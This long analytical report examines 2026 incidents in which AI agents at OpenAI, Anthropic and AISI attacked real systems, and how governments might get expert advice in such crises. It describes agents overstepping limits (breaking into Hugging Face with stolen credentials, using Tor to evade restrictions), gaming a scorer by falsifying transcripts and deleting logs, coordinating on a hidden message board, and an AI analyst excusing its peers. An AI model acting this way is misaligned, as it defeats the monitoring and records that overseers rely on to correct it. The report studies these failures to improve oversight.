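Most of the agents examined seem to have known that they were out of bounds. A few withdrew, and others set unexpected limits. When one agent proposed sending a polite email to the owner of a private dataset, another agent, which had helped start the attack, vetoed the idea as social engineering. No agent told a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only between three and six cases in which an agent considered doing so.

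### What outsiders could not have known

Hugging Face had good evidence of what happened on its own systems. Its forensic analysis counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. But the company could not see what happened inside OpenAI. In July, Fortune (2026) quoted a Hugging Face employee who described what "the agent", singular, had been doing and gave the usual explanation at the time, that the models were trying to get the answers to a benchmark.

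Cotra, one of the investigators, believed much the same before the inquiry began. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists five things that turned out to be wrong or unexpected: the number of agents, how much they communicated, their goals, their willingness to make sacrifices for each other, and their efforts to manipulate their own logs. Cotra studies AI risk professionally and had followed the public reports, so an official relying on those reports would probably not have done better.

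The inquiry deserves only part of the credit for correcting this picture. OpenAI described the message board at a security conference on August 5, while the inquiry was still going on, and might have published more of the story anyway. Its technical report also draws on the investigators' work, so it is hard to tell what the company would have found alone.

However, the August reports differ in what they emphasize about the agents' goals. OpenAI's technical report mostly describes agents looking for solutions to their tasks, including at Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues conclude that learning about the scorer was usually the stronger motive. OpenAI's shorter post partly supports this view, saying that worry about the scorer kept many agents working on the attack days after they had the right answer.

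The difference affects what to do next. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of a model deleting the code that monitors it. If the model was merely confused, a simple filter that blocks destructive actions until a user approves them should be enough. If it meant to escape oversight, it will get round the filter, and the company needs something stronger and more expensive. In the Hugging Face case, agents that only wanted answers might stop if the answers were harder to find. Agents that will work for days to deceive whatever is judging them are a problem for any automated evaluation, including the tests officials would use to decide whether to order a halt.

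### The terms of access

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, apart from the scope and terms of the inquiry. It let them publish only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in their private version, and it commented on the report's emphasis and tone. The investigators state at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. This practice is useful because readers could not otherwise tell a harmless redaction from a damaging one.

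Wijk and colleagues worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They acknowledge that this worry influenced some of their judgement calls, but they stand by their conclusions.

The scope limited the analysis more seriously than the redactions did. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the analysis concentrated on July 7 to 13. It did not cover the signals in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's response, the quality of the company's safeguards or the likely effect of its planned fixes. For anyone who wants to know whether warnings work, the most interesting question is why staff who saw the signs in June let the testing continue, and only OpenAI has given a detailed answer.

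A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* praised the investigators but criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent inquiry on such restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates American air crashes, and thought that legislators should consider compelling it after sufficiently severe incidents. Platformer, by contrast, points out that OpenAI did not have to publish this much detail.

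Both are right. OpenAI was more open than the law required, and the arrangement is weak because it relies on companies choosing to be open. A company with a more embarrassing incident, or one close to a decisive lead over its competitors, could refuse to let anyone in.

### Replaying an incident

AISI had no such trouble with access, because its incident happened in a test it was running itself. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs. Anthropic's lower figures of nine in 43 presumably cover only the runs with Mythos 5. An alert reached AISI's staff after about three days, and they contained the incident within an hour.

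At OpenAI, 11 days passed between the new message board and the alert that finally stopped the testing. The comparison with AISI is a little unfair, since OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents and AISI did only 122 runs. But AISI probably also acted quickly after its alert partly because the people who received it understood the test and could stop it, whereas at OpenAI that knowledge was spread over several teams.

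AISI could also run replays, which METR could not. A transcript records what a model did and the reasons it gave, but those may not be the real reasons. In a replay, investigators test an explanation by rebuilding the situation in simulation, changing one detail and checking whether the model behaves as the explanation predicts.

In the replays that AISI published in October, telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower its attack rate. If the model had attacked real projects only because it thought they were simulated, this information should have made it attack less often, so that belief can't be the whole explanation. Newer Claude models attacked less in the same scenario, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may only be a better ability to recognise a replay.

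METR's investigators could not run the internal model behind the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had deactivated it, encrypted it and cut off even its own researchers' access. This was a sensible precaution, but it ruled out the best method for finding out why the model had misbehaved. A secure, disconnected facility would let investigators run a quarantined model while keeping it contained. The facility would have to exist before the incident, since nobody will want to rush to build one when there is already a dangerous model to study.

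Anthropic's September assessment of its own four break-ins shows how much a first explanation can change. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that the company revised its July account, now judging that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic also tried an automated monitor, which flagged about 1% of the models' actions when it could read their reasoning and about 50% when it could not. Apparently the reasoning made the actions seem less suspicious to the monitor. Anyone using AI to read transcripts could easily run the same comparison, and a large gap would be a reason to distrust the more lenient reading.

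### What changed afterwards

The clearest effects were inside OpenAI, which now requires automated monitoring of models' written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For the most severe alerts, it expects on-call staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI has also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

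The 30-minute rule is probably the most valuable of these changes, because it changes the default from continuing to pausing. On June 27 the run continued because nobody thought it had to stop. Under the new rule, staff who found agents using an unauthorised message board could not have called the alert false, and would have been expected to pause the run if the system had rated the alert severe enough. Even if most alerts are false, pausing an evaluation for an afternoon does very little harm.

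OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may be true, but the company improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, so they ought to do well on it, and the next incident will be a fairer test.

The investigation also found a cause that OpenAI could address. Before the incident, none of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those tasks are 22% of the benchmark but were 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI is now training models to report a broken task or stop safely instead of trying ever more questionable methods. This remedy should be useful for any model trained in a similar way, and OpenAI could not have identified it from an ability score.

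The incident led OpenAI to pause reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in late August. The company attributes its tighter safeguards partly to the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model, so the incident was not the only reason. Still, the incident helped bring about a costly delay that months of internal warning signs had not.

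An effect on legislation is harder to find. The AI Kill Switch Act preceded both reports by about a month, so its sponsors were reacting only to the fact that the hack had happened. The FRONTIER Act's plan for independent verifiers inside AI companies would address some of the complaints about access, but it is unclear whether the inquiry influenced it.

METR had called for independent investigations of root causes before its own inquiry began. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and to investigate the worst ones in depth, with outside researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it. Those researchers should be able to:

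- run every model involved and try to reproduce its behaviour
- read complete transcripts and interview staff
- search the training data for similar incidents
- ideally, retrain models without parts of that data to see which parts caused the behaviour

In the Hugging Face inquiry, the investigators received nearly complete transcripts and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, but had no other access. Their report therefore explains how the agents reasoned in July, but only OpenAI has examined how training produced that reasoning.

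Records of past incidents don't guarantee that anyone will act on them. In May 2026, METR published a report documenting 44 incidents in which AI agents had acted against their users' intentions. Some of the agents escaped from test environments or tried to hide what they had done. OpenAI was among the companies that contributed to the report. The Hugging Face attack happened two months later.

### Keeping pace with a takeoff

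The reports on the Hugging Face attack appeared 36 days after OpenAI's disclosure, which is quick for an accident investigation. METR thinks a full root-cause inquiry could take weeks or months. At the pace of AI development in late 2026, the findings could be somewhat out of date by then.

What matters is whether investigators finish before the next serious incident. If incidents happen at random, with an average gap of m days, the chance that none occurs during an investigation lasting T days is

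chance of finishing in time = e^(−T/m)

If serious incidents happen every 180 days on average, a 36-day investigation has an 82% chance of finishing before the next one. If takeoff shortens the average gap to 30 days, the chance falls to 30%, and investigators would have to finish in six days to bring it back to 82%. The formula is somewhat too pessimistic because companies can act on early findings. OpenAI, for example, had shut down the model and tightened its controls well before the reports came out. But the formula also leaves out the time an organisation needs to put a lesson into practice, which makes it too optimistic.

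The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises, but they also needed the weeks in between, when OpenAI was collecting data and they were revising drafts. Companies could save much of that time by keeping complete, searchable transcripts from the start. Most of the remaining work is reading, which only AI can do much faster.

### Altered records and AI readers

Agents had altered at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, about 7%, to show one command when they had really run another. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests of the technique. The investigators argue that if agents had falsified their records on a large scale, some half-successful attempts should also have turned up, and none did. Their argument is reasonable, but it relies on what the investigators would expect to see, and better forgeries would leave less evidence.

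The agents also tried to delete evidence. They could edit some logs, but OpenAI recorded the transcripts by a separate mechanism, and the investigators found no case in which an agent had changed them. The lesson is to store records where the systems they describe cannot reach them. Investigators could have lost the message board, because agents had gained far-reaching control over the service that hosted it by July 19, and OpenAI did not copy the board until July 20.

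The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and very few showed any interest in deceiving people. They did alter records that people later relied on, but only because the scorer and the investigators would have used the same records.

The investigators' tools also weakened the investigation. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the reading, was one of the two models under investigation, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent-sounding description, and the AI analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI analyst reviewed the case and suggested that the first may have been too harsh, because the agent had "approval from the board". Albergotti objects that this approval came from the agent's accomplices, since the "board" was the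 agents' own message board.

Honest mistakes were also common. An early scan for deception missed the altered transcripts entirely, and one analyst left a large amount of data out of a chart, which nobody noticed for some time. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but they say their method would not have been robust if it had.

Using the same model to check its own work would do little to fix this, because it would have the same blind spots. A model from another company would be a better check. OpenAI may be unwilling to send its transcripts to a competitor, but investigators could run a model with downloadable weights on OpenAI's computers.

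Greenblatt, who half-jokingly called the inquiry a "slop-vestigation", gives four reasons why it worked as well as it did, and doubts that they will hold in future:

- The agents reasoned and communicated in ordinary language. Later models may do most of their reasoning internally, where nobody can read it.
- The incident was large, but later ones could involve teams of agents running entire companies.
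- The agents were not generally much more capable than people.
- The investigators had no strong reason to think that their AI analysts would sabotage the inquiry.

This is a personal view, although the limitations listed in the joint report lend it some support. AISI's findings on monitoring suggest that the first condition is already weakening. The last may be the most important in a takeoff. Once investigators distrust the only tools fast enough to read the evidence, they have to either accept a quick answer they can't rely on or wait for one that may come too late. Greenblatt thinks the overall trend is bad because incidents are becoming harder to understand, and better AI isn't improving people's understanding fast enough to keep up.

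### Whether the next system will be similar

The findings are also useful only if the next dangerous system resembles the last one. Within a single generation of models, the resemblance seems fairly strong. In the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, models went far beyond the limits of a cybersecurity test to complete it. Wijk and colleagues mention reports that other companies' agents improvised message boards too. On July 19, agents running on a different internal OpenAI model, from the same family as Astra, used material that the earlier agents had left behind. A lesson learned at one company in August could therefore have helped another in September.

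The lessons are much less certain to hold after a large jump in ability. OpenAI can train models to stop when a task is broken, which should help with any system that misbehaves because it is stuck, but not with one that pursues something other than a good score. Lessons about organisation may last longer because they depend less on the model. Whatever the next system is like, a company will still need complete logs, staff who know whom to tell, and a rule for stopping when they are unsure.

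All of this assumes that people will still be able to investigate the first serious incident. The agents at Hugging Face made no great effort to hide from people, and Cotra doubts that there will be another warning this clear before it is too late. In August, Cotra expected that within six months leading AI agents would probably be able to set up a "rogue deployment", meaning copies of a model that keep running inside a company without its knowledge. Such agents could then tamper with the systems meant to detect them. If they succeeded, the company might never learn of the incident, and a team called in later on a suspicion could be reading logs that the agents had fabricated to mislead it.

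## What can trained evaluators do for a government in a crisis?

A full investigation takes weeks, but a head of government who learns of an AI emergency in the morning will have to make some decisions by the evening. Few presidents or prime ministers could make sense of an AI agent's transcript, and most of their usual advisers couldn't either. People who test models for a living can help with part of this if the government can reach them.

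### Questions for the first day

Suppose a company rings the government to say that agents running on an unreleased model have broken into several outside networks, and that it isn't sure it has stopped them all. The head of government would probably ask:

| Question | What evaluation experience adds | Who else has to help |
|---|---|---|
| Is it real? | Knowledge of how alarms go wrong | Whoever reported the incident |
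| What can the system do? | Earlier scores, and quick new tests if there is access | The developer, and specialists in biology or cyber defence |
| Is the company's account reliable? | Knowing which records to ask for | Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers |
| Who can stop it? | Some idea of how many copies exist and where | Cloud providers, data centre operators and lawyers |
| Is a foreign government involved? | Very little | Intelligence agencies |
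| What would a shutdown break? | Very little | Hospitals, banks and other users |

Evaluators are well prepared to judge whether an alarm is real, because they see so many false ones. In AISI's sabotage study, every flagged transcript that people checked turned out to be innocent. An experienced tester would read the raw transcript instead of the company's summary, check whether the agents had internet access, and ask how often the same alarm had been false. Experience helps less in judging how serious a real warning sign is. OpenAI's staff knew their agents well, but in June 2026 they advised that a run could continue after finding agents using an improvised message board.

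Evaluators can estimate what the system can do by starting from the scores of the company's earlier models and asking what has changed since, such as new tools, more computing power or missing safeguards. They could also run a few tests within hours if they had an isolated copy of the model. Otherwise they would be extrapolating, and at the pace of AI progress in late 2026, a score from the spring may be a poor guide to a model from the autumn.

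Evaluation experience may be most valuable for checking the company's account, because first accounts are often wrong even when the company is honest. In September, Anthropic revised its July explanation of its own break-ins. A tester would know to ask how many transcripts exist, who chose the ones provided, whether the agents could have edited them, and how the company knows that no copy is still running. The last question would have been worth asking at OpenAI, which found another version of its model six days after reporting that it had shut down the whole model family.

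Ordinary cybersecurity staff could do part of this work, and a government has good reason to involve them. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament, Britain's AI minister wrote that existing security practice and comprehensive monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the summer's incidents (Narayan, 2026). Security staff can trace an intrusion and close it off, but they have less practice than trained evaluators in judging whether a model believed it was in a simulation, or whether it would try again.

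### What a manual can teach

Some of what evaluators know is easy to pass on. AISI released an Engineering Playbook in June 2026 and published parts of its evaluation software, so another government could copy much of its test environment. According to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, more than 400 civil servants have taken a course on frontier AI that two people developed at AISI. Evaluators can also write down contact lists, reporting forms, agreed thresholds and the questions in the table for others to use.

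Other skills seem to come only from testing models. One is knowing what an ordinary transcript looks like, since agents often do odd things that don't matter. Another is noticing when a low score reflects a badly designed test or a model performing below its ability. Testers also learn how a particular company's staff answer questions, and whether staff who say "we have no evidence of that" have looked for any.

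Even experienced testers have to learn a lot on the spot. The investigators at OpenAI were about as experienced as anyone available, yet they misunderstood the incident at first and needed several visits to correct their mistake. Their experience probably helped most by making them insist on more data before drawing conclusions.

These skills also go out of date quickly. Someone who stopped testing models in early 2025 would have little experience with large groups of agents coordinating, or with a model that routinely considers whether it is being tested. A government therefore can't train a team once and keep it in reserve for five years. The team has to keep testing current models, which is the main reason crisis advice and routine evaluation need the same people.

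Nobody appears to have measured how much better experienced evaluators are at this than other capable technical staff. An inexpensive exercise could measure the difference by giving both groups the same set of real and misleading transcripts and comparing their speed and accuracy.

### What the preparedness studies found

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how the US government would cope with three hypothetical emergencies: a powerful system escaping human control, a foreign actor stealing a powerful model, and users bypassing a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. For each, the researchers described a plausible course of events, then asked how the government could detect and respond to it, and what was missing.

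In their loss-of-control scenario, one generation of AI makes a company's research two to three times as fast, and early estimates for the next generation suggest a tenfold speed-up. Evaluations show that the new model is close to being able to deceive its overseers reliably and can tell when it is being tested. The evaluators doubt they could tell if it was lying. A few employees are frightened but don't know whom in government to contact, and the officials who have heard of such risks rank them below others. The company goes ahead because it fears that a less careful competitor will.

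The evaluators in this story do their job well, but their work makes no difference because nobody with the power to act is listening. Wasil and colleagues therefore concentrate on connecting evaluators with people who can act. They recommend regular government interviews with company staff, a hotline whose operators can recognise an AI emergency, and auditors based inside companies, modelled on the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. An emergency response unit would forecast dangerous abilities, coordinate departments and alert national security advisers. Regular drills would test whether these arrangements work.

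The scenario's first stage no longer looks far-fetched, though the tenfold stage is still fiction. METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026, which is at the bottom of the scenario's range for the earlier generation. METR does not attribute the whole increase to AI.

A year later, in the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that people would struggle even to agree that an emergency had begun. There was no clear consensus on which abilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs were best, and companies' safety frameworks had no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Detection relied on pre-release tests and developers' own monitoring, with little outside checking. Somani and colleagues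 want governments and developers to agree on a definition and criteria for detection, and developers to practise their procedures for raising an alarm.

A shared definition would save an adviser from spending the first morning establishing what the words mean, but the adviser would still have to judge whether a particular incident met the definition.

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), focuses more on where the experts work. It found that a handful of companies held most of the technical expertise in advanced AI but had neither national security expertise nor a commercial incentive to manage risks to the country. CNAS recommended making CAISI the lead agency for AI risks across the US government and funding it properly. It also called for contingency plans, a way to learn from incidents, and regular exercises that include companies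 and nonprofits.

These studies all rest mainly on reasoning and analogy, since no government had yet handled a serious loss-of-control emergency when they were published. They agree on the need for exercises, clearer triggers and better access, but these are standard recommendations for almost any emergency, so the agreement is less significant than it seems.

### Telling an accident from an adversary

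Gruetzemacher (2026) argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that the right response after an alarm depends on the kind of incident. In an accidental incident, people lose control because of how systems interact, for instance when many agents act faster than anyone can supervise them. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers for these incidents, meaning automatic stops that are prepared in advance and easy to reset, like the halts that stock exchanges use when prices crash. In an adversarial incident, a system deliberately works to undermine human control and will adapt to whatever people do, so Gruetzemacher recommends deliberate escalation until somebody has verified that the threat is gone.

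Both kinds of response have three levels of severity. The lowest level of response to an adversary includes closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. The middle level includes shutting down networks and denying the system computing power. At the highest level, the government shuts down power and other critical infrastructure, accepting catastrophic side effects to prevent something worse.

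The framework deliberately leaves out detection, verification and the role of evaluations, and Gruetzemacher argues that a response should still function when detection and verification work badly. This is plausible for circuit-breakers, since one tripped by mistake is easy to reset. It is harder to accept for escalation, because a government that mistakes an accident for an adversary might shut down a national network unnecessarily, and the opposite mistake could give a hostile system time to spread.

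Evaluators could help with that diagnosis, although the Hugging Face attack shows it can be difficult. The agents coordinated without anyone planning it, which fits the accidental category. They also hid evidence and tried to deceive an automated scorer, which looks adversarial, but very few showed interest in deceiving people. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the categories can overlap. On the first day, an adviser might reasonably recommend the adversarial measures for the lowest severity class and hold off on more drastic ones until someone had read more transcripts.

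Advisers would also have work to do after containment. Gruetzemacher warns that relaxing containment before removing the threat puts people back where they started, because a hostile system may have left dormant copies on other machines. An official under pressure to reconnect a hospital network would want an adviser to say how thorough the search for copies had been.

### A simulated emergency

*Responding to the Unknown* (2025), from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a crisis exercise that researchers ran on April 8, 2025, on the sidelines of a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington. Participants played parts of the US government, including the CIA and the State Department, and foreign actors such as China. They first heard about the institute's research on AI risks, then received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company.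 Later they learned of possible foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure, and signs that China might have discovered artificial general intelligence.

The teams struggled to verify the intelligence, decide what response was proportionate, and work out what they could legally and ethically do. The organisers concluded that current approaches to crisis response may not suit the speed and ambiguity of AI threats. One participant, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual", and doubted that anyone could write one that covered every threat.

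This was a workshop, and the published account gives no scores, timings or comparison with a team that had better advice. It is reasonable evidence that well-informed people find such a situation confusing, but hardly any evidence about what would help. The scenario was also harder than the one in the table above, because the players had to work out both what had happened at the company and what China was doing. An evaluator could have helped with the question about the company but would have known no more than anyone else about China. In a real crisis, a good adviser would have to admit that limit, even to a president who was waiting for an answer.

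Exercises can be much smaller than this. In-Q-Tel (2026), the investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, offers a role-play in which participants deal with a fictional AI system that has gone wrong in a high-stakes setting. It takes 60 minutes, which is short enough that a minister might attend.

### China's emergency plan

China has gone further than Britain or the United States in including AI in its national emergency planning. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 listed AI security incidents with earthquakes and infectious diseases as areas needing "mass monitoring and prevention". Two months later, President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

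Chinese law divides the handling of any emergency into four phases: preparing, watching for early signs, responding and rebuilding. In September 2025, the national cybersecurity standards committee issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI. They sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and call on providers to prepare, monitor continuously and review their response afterwards. An official in an AI emergency could therefore use procedures the country has already used in floods and epidemics.

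The official would need more than procedures, however. Zhang and colleagues find that preparedness for AI catastrophes is still underdeveloped, and that existing measures mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. To pass an assessment before release, a provider must show, among other things, that its model upholds core socialist values, which would be little help in judging whether the model could escape. The researchers recommend that regulators require tests for catastrophic risks and make developers commit in advance to safety measures at particular thresholds.

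Some Chinese organisations have begun this work. A framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI sets "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk, and DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication without publishing the results. If DeepSeek keeps those results to itself, even a well-organised emergency committee in Beijing could have to wait for the company to explain what its model can do.

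### SAGE in early 2020

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) is a useful comparison because Britain already had this system for scientific advice when COVID-19 arrived. SAGE has no fixed membership. The government's chief scientific adviser convenes it for a particular emergency, chooses the experts, and passes their advice to ministers and their emergency committee, COBR.

SAGE first met about the new virus on January 22, 2020, roughly three weeks after the first reports from Wuhan and nine days before Britain announced its first cases. This was quick for a government committee, and it was possible because the chair, the procedures and several groups of disease modellers were already in place.

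By late February, SAGE was working with a reasonable worst case in which 80% of the population caught the virus and 1% of those infected died, which implies more than 500,000 deaths. Ministers therefore had a good idea of the possible scale almost a month before the lockdown of March 23.

The advice was weaker on timing. Data reached the modellers several days late, and on March 12 the government stopped testing most people with symptoms outside hospital. In mid-March, SAGE thought cases were doubling every five to six days, but later estimates were closer to three. Over two weeks, cases grow about sixfold if they double every five and a half days and about 25-fold if they double every three. The advisers understood epidemics well, but their picture of this one was out of date. On March 16 they advised stricter social distancing as soon as possible.

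Ministers also used the advice badly. Boris Johnson did not chair COBR on the virus until March 2. The government said it was following the science, but scientific evidence could not determine how to weigh deaths against the harms of a lockdown. The official COVID-19 inquiry found in November 2025 that a lack of clear objectives from ministers had limited what SAGE could do. Two parliamentary committees had concluded in 2021 that officials and scientists shared a degree of groupthink, and that ministers should have challenged the advice more. The inquiry cited modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England during the first wave. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, but even a much lower one would mean the delay led to many deaths.

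AI evaluators could easily repeat the timing error. If a company gives them yesterday's count of running copies or last month's version of a model to test, even an excellent analysis may describe the wrong situation. The remedy is to get live records from the company and state the data's age with every estimate.

In other ways, evaluators would be worse off than SAGE. They have only a few incidents from one summer to learn from, whereas epidemiologists had earlier pandemics. AI models, unlike viruses, can also behave differently when they are being tested.

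Without the modellers, ministers would probably have recognised the danger even later, so SAGE's failures don't justify doing without advisers. The failures do suggest that a minister should tell AI advisers what the government is trying to achieve, and should give someone the job of arguing against the consensus. Outsiders also had trouble seeing which kinds of expertise were missing from SAGE, because the government did not publish the names of its participants until May 2020.

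### When advice would arrive in time

Governments need to name their advisers before an emergency. An official who has to find experts during one will tend to choose whoever is best known, or whoever the company in trouble recommends. Naming people early also leaves time to check for conflicts of interest, which are common because most experts in the field have worked for a leading AI company or receive access from one.

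The advisers also need security clearance, because the most important facts may be secret. In the United States, clearance for the most sensitive material typically takes months. In Davidson's fast case, the whole takeoff lasts about four months, so an expert who applies at the beginning might not be cleared until around the end. It would be better to clear 20 people in advance, even though they may never be needed.

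Evaluators with clearance are no use if nobody can reach them. One of them has to be on call at weekends, with a deputy and a short route to the head of government. If an adviser's message has to pass through four layers of officials, each could delay it by a day. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes that an expanded CAISI give rapid risk assessments and warnings directly to the president. This would save time, but it would also make it easier for one mistaken team to frighten a president.

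Advisers and decision-makers should practise together before a crisis. A minister who has done even a short exercise will know that "we found no evidence" differs from "we ruled it out", and the adviser will know which details to leave out. Exercises also show the minister how often evaluators are wrong, which is better to learn before acting on their advice.

The hardest condition to meet may be that the advisers are available. After an incident, the company wants the best evaluators to help contain it, investigators want them to read the transcripts, and the government wants them in the capital. In August 2026, the investigators from METR and Redwood Research were busy at OpenAI and AISI was dealing with an incident of its own, so several of the obvious advisers would have been hard to get for another emergency that month.

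A calculation with made-up numbers shows why a longer list doesn't necessarily help. Suppose a government has three named advisers, and each has a 60% chance of being free and reachable within two hours. If their availability is independent, then

chance of reaching at least one = 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94%

But suppose all three work for the same organisation, and there is a 50% chance that the emergency has already occupied its whole team. The chance that at least one of them is free falls to 47%. Adding more people from that organisation can never raise it above 50%. Adding one person from elsewhere, with the same 60% chance of being free, raises it from 47% to 79%. A government should therefore spread its list across several organisations and reserve a few people whom neither companies nor investigators may borrow.

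### Who would advise London and Washington

In February 2026, a member of the British parliament asked what mechanisms coordinated preparedness across the government for loss of control of AI. Narayan (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence*, describing AISI's research and its funding for alignment projects but naming no crisis mechanism.

The summer's incidents partly changed this. In September, Narayan announced £115 million for two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one to build the government's ability to respond to incidents involving AI agents. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reported that AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre were working out how to respond to such incidents. It acknowledged that a major one could move faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments are designed for, and that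 handling it would require new expertise.

AISI has the people for this, with more than a hundred technical experts according to Narayan's speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). It can also get the prime minister's attention. On November 29, the AI Security Institute (2026) sent Andy Burnham a four-page letter, which his office published the next day. In it, AISI warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The letter doesn't show that AISI could reach the prime minister at short notice in a crisis, but it helps that he already knows who AISI is.

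Even if the new arrangements work, they leave a gap when the incident is AISI's own, as it was in July 2026. The government's natural adviser is then also the organisation whose account needs checking. That time, AISI stopped the activity, investigated and published the results. In a worse case, ministers would want a second opinion, perhaps from CAISI or the National Cyber Security Centre.

It is less clear whom a US president would call. The government's July 2025 AI Action Plan directed CAISI's parent agency to help bring AI into the work of incident response teams. By May 2026, the agency was still studying the problem. In the slides *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) described two planned workstreams, one on attacks against AI systems and the other on their misuse and malfunction, and asked whether existing guidance was sufficient. The Future Society, a nonprofit that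 works on AI emergencies, points out that no federal plan governs what happens when a system crosses a dangerous threshold, and that a duty to report incidents does not provide for a response to them.

The directives that President Trump issued in June left CAISI's position unsettled. According to *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in government, the executive order required only that CAISI's parent agency be consulted on a new test of models' hacking abilities. The accompanying national security memorandum did not mention the Commerce Department. The order gave the National Security Agency (NSA) the central role of deciding which models need special treatment, although the NSA's AI staff reportedly work with CAISI on evaluations. Roles were also changing quickly. The Treasury, which had very little to do with AI policy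 six months earlier, had become a leading voice on AI security.

The memorandum creates something close to a list of advisers. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls it the AI National Security Strategic Reserve and says it will consist of top experts from outside government. Horizon describes it as a vetted pool of people the government can call on when needed, and Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* adds that it will draw on private-sector talent. Vetting people in advance would deal with one of the slowest steps in bringing in outside experts. But Small Wars Journal (2026) calls the idea novel and untested, and lists clearance timelines among its practical problems.

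Drawing reservists from AI companies also creates conflicts of interest. If the emergency is at OpenAI, its employees can't independently assess the company's account, and a competitor's employees might gain from a shutdown. They may also be needed at their own companies to check whether their models have the same fault. The reserve would be safer with a core of people from CAISI, universities and independent evaluators, with company staff on hand to explain how the systems work.

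Chatham House, the London think tank, wants the network of national AI institutes to have formal roles in crises and to host rapid-response teams drawn from allied countries, because the institutes already test models together and have agreements with the leading companies. A British team could then advise Washington while American evaluators were busy inside a company, or the other way round. Security clearances would be harder to arrange across borders, so such a team would probably have to start with countries that already share intelligence.

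## What is left when events move faster than people can deliberate?

In July 2026, AISI and OpenAI each had to stop AI agents that were attacking real targets. Both were willing to do so, and neither needed a court's permission, so their response times are a fair guide to how fast capable organisations can currently act.

### Response times in July 2026

The agents' unsanctioned activity at AISI began on July 25, according to the institute's *Incident Report* (2026). An alert reached staff on the morning of July 28, and within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines. At OpenAI, agents set up their new message board on July 8, and an alert led the company to investigate on July 19. It had begun containing the agents by the next day, but did not find the last running version of the model until July 29. METR and Redwood Research published their report on August 26, 44 days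 after the attack on Hugging Face ended and 49 days after the message board appeared.

Suppose the point of no return had come 30 days, seven days or one day after the trouble began:

| Response | Time taken | 30 days | 7 days | 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI stops its tests | 3 days | In time | In time | Too late |
| OpenAI begins containment | 12 days | In time | Too late | Too late |
| OpenAI shuts down the last version it finds | 21 days | In time | Too late | Too late |
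| METR and Redwood publish their report | 49 days | Too late | Too late | Too late |

The results depend on the date from which the days are counted. Agents had already gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's internal services on June 26. If the count starts then, OpenAI took 33 days to find the last version and would have missed even the 30-day deadline.

The table slightly understates the investigators' progress. METR (2026) notes that they had given OpenAI a first report before they returned on August 5, 28 days after the message board appeared. But they had read too few transcripts by then to draw confident conclusions, so an official facing a 30-day deadline would have had little more than their early impressions.

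AISI took almost all of the three days to notice the problem. One agent had used Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, to get around restrictions on the software platform GitHub. AISI's general security monitoring flagged the data leaving through Tor. If the agent had found another route, AISI might have taken much longer to notice. It is now adding monitoring that watches each evaluation as it runs and can block an action.

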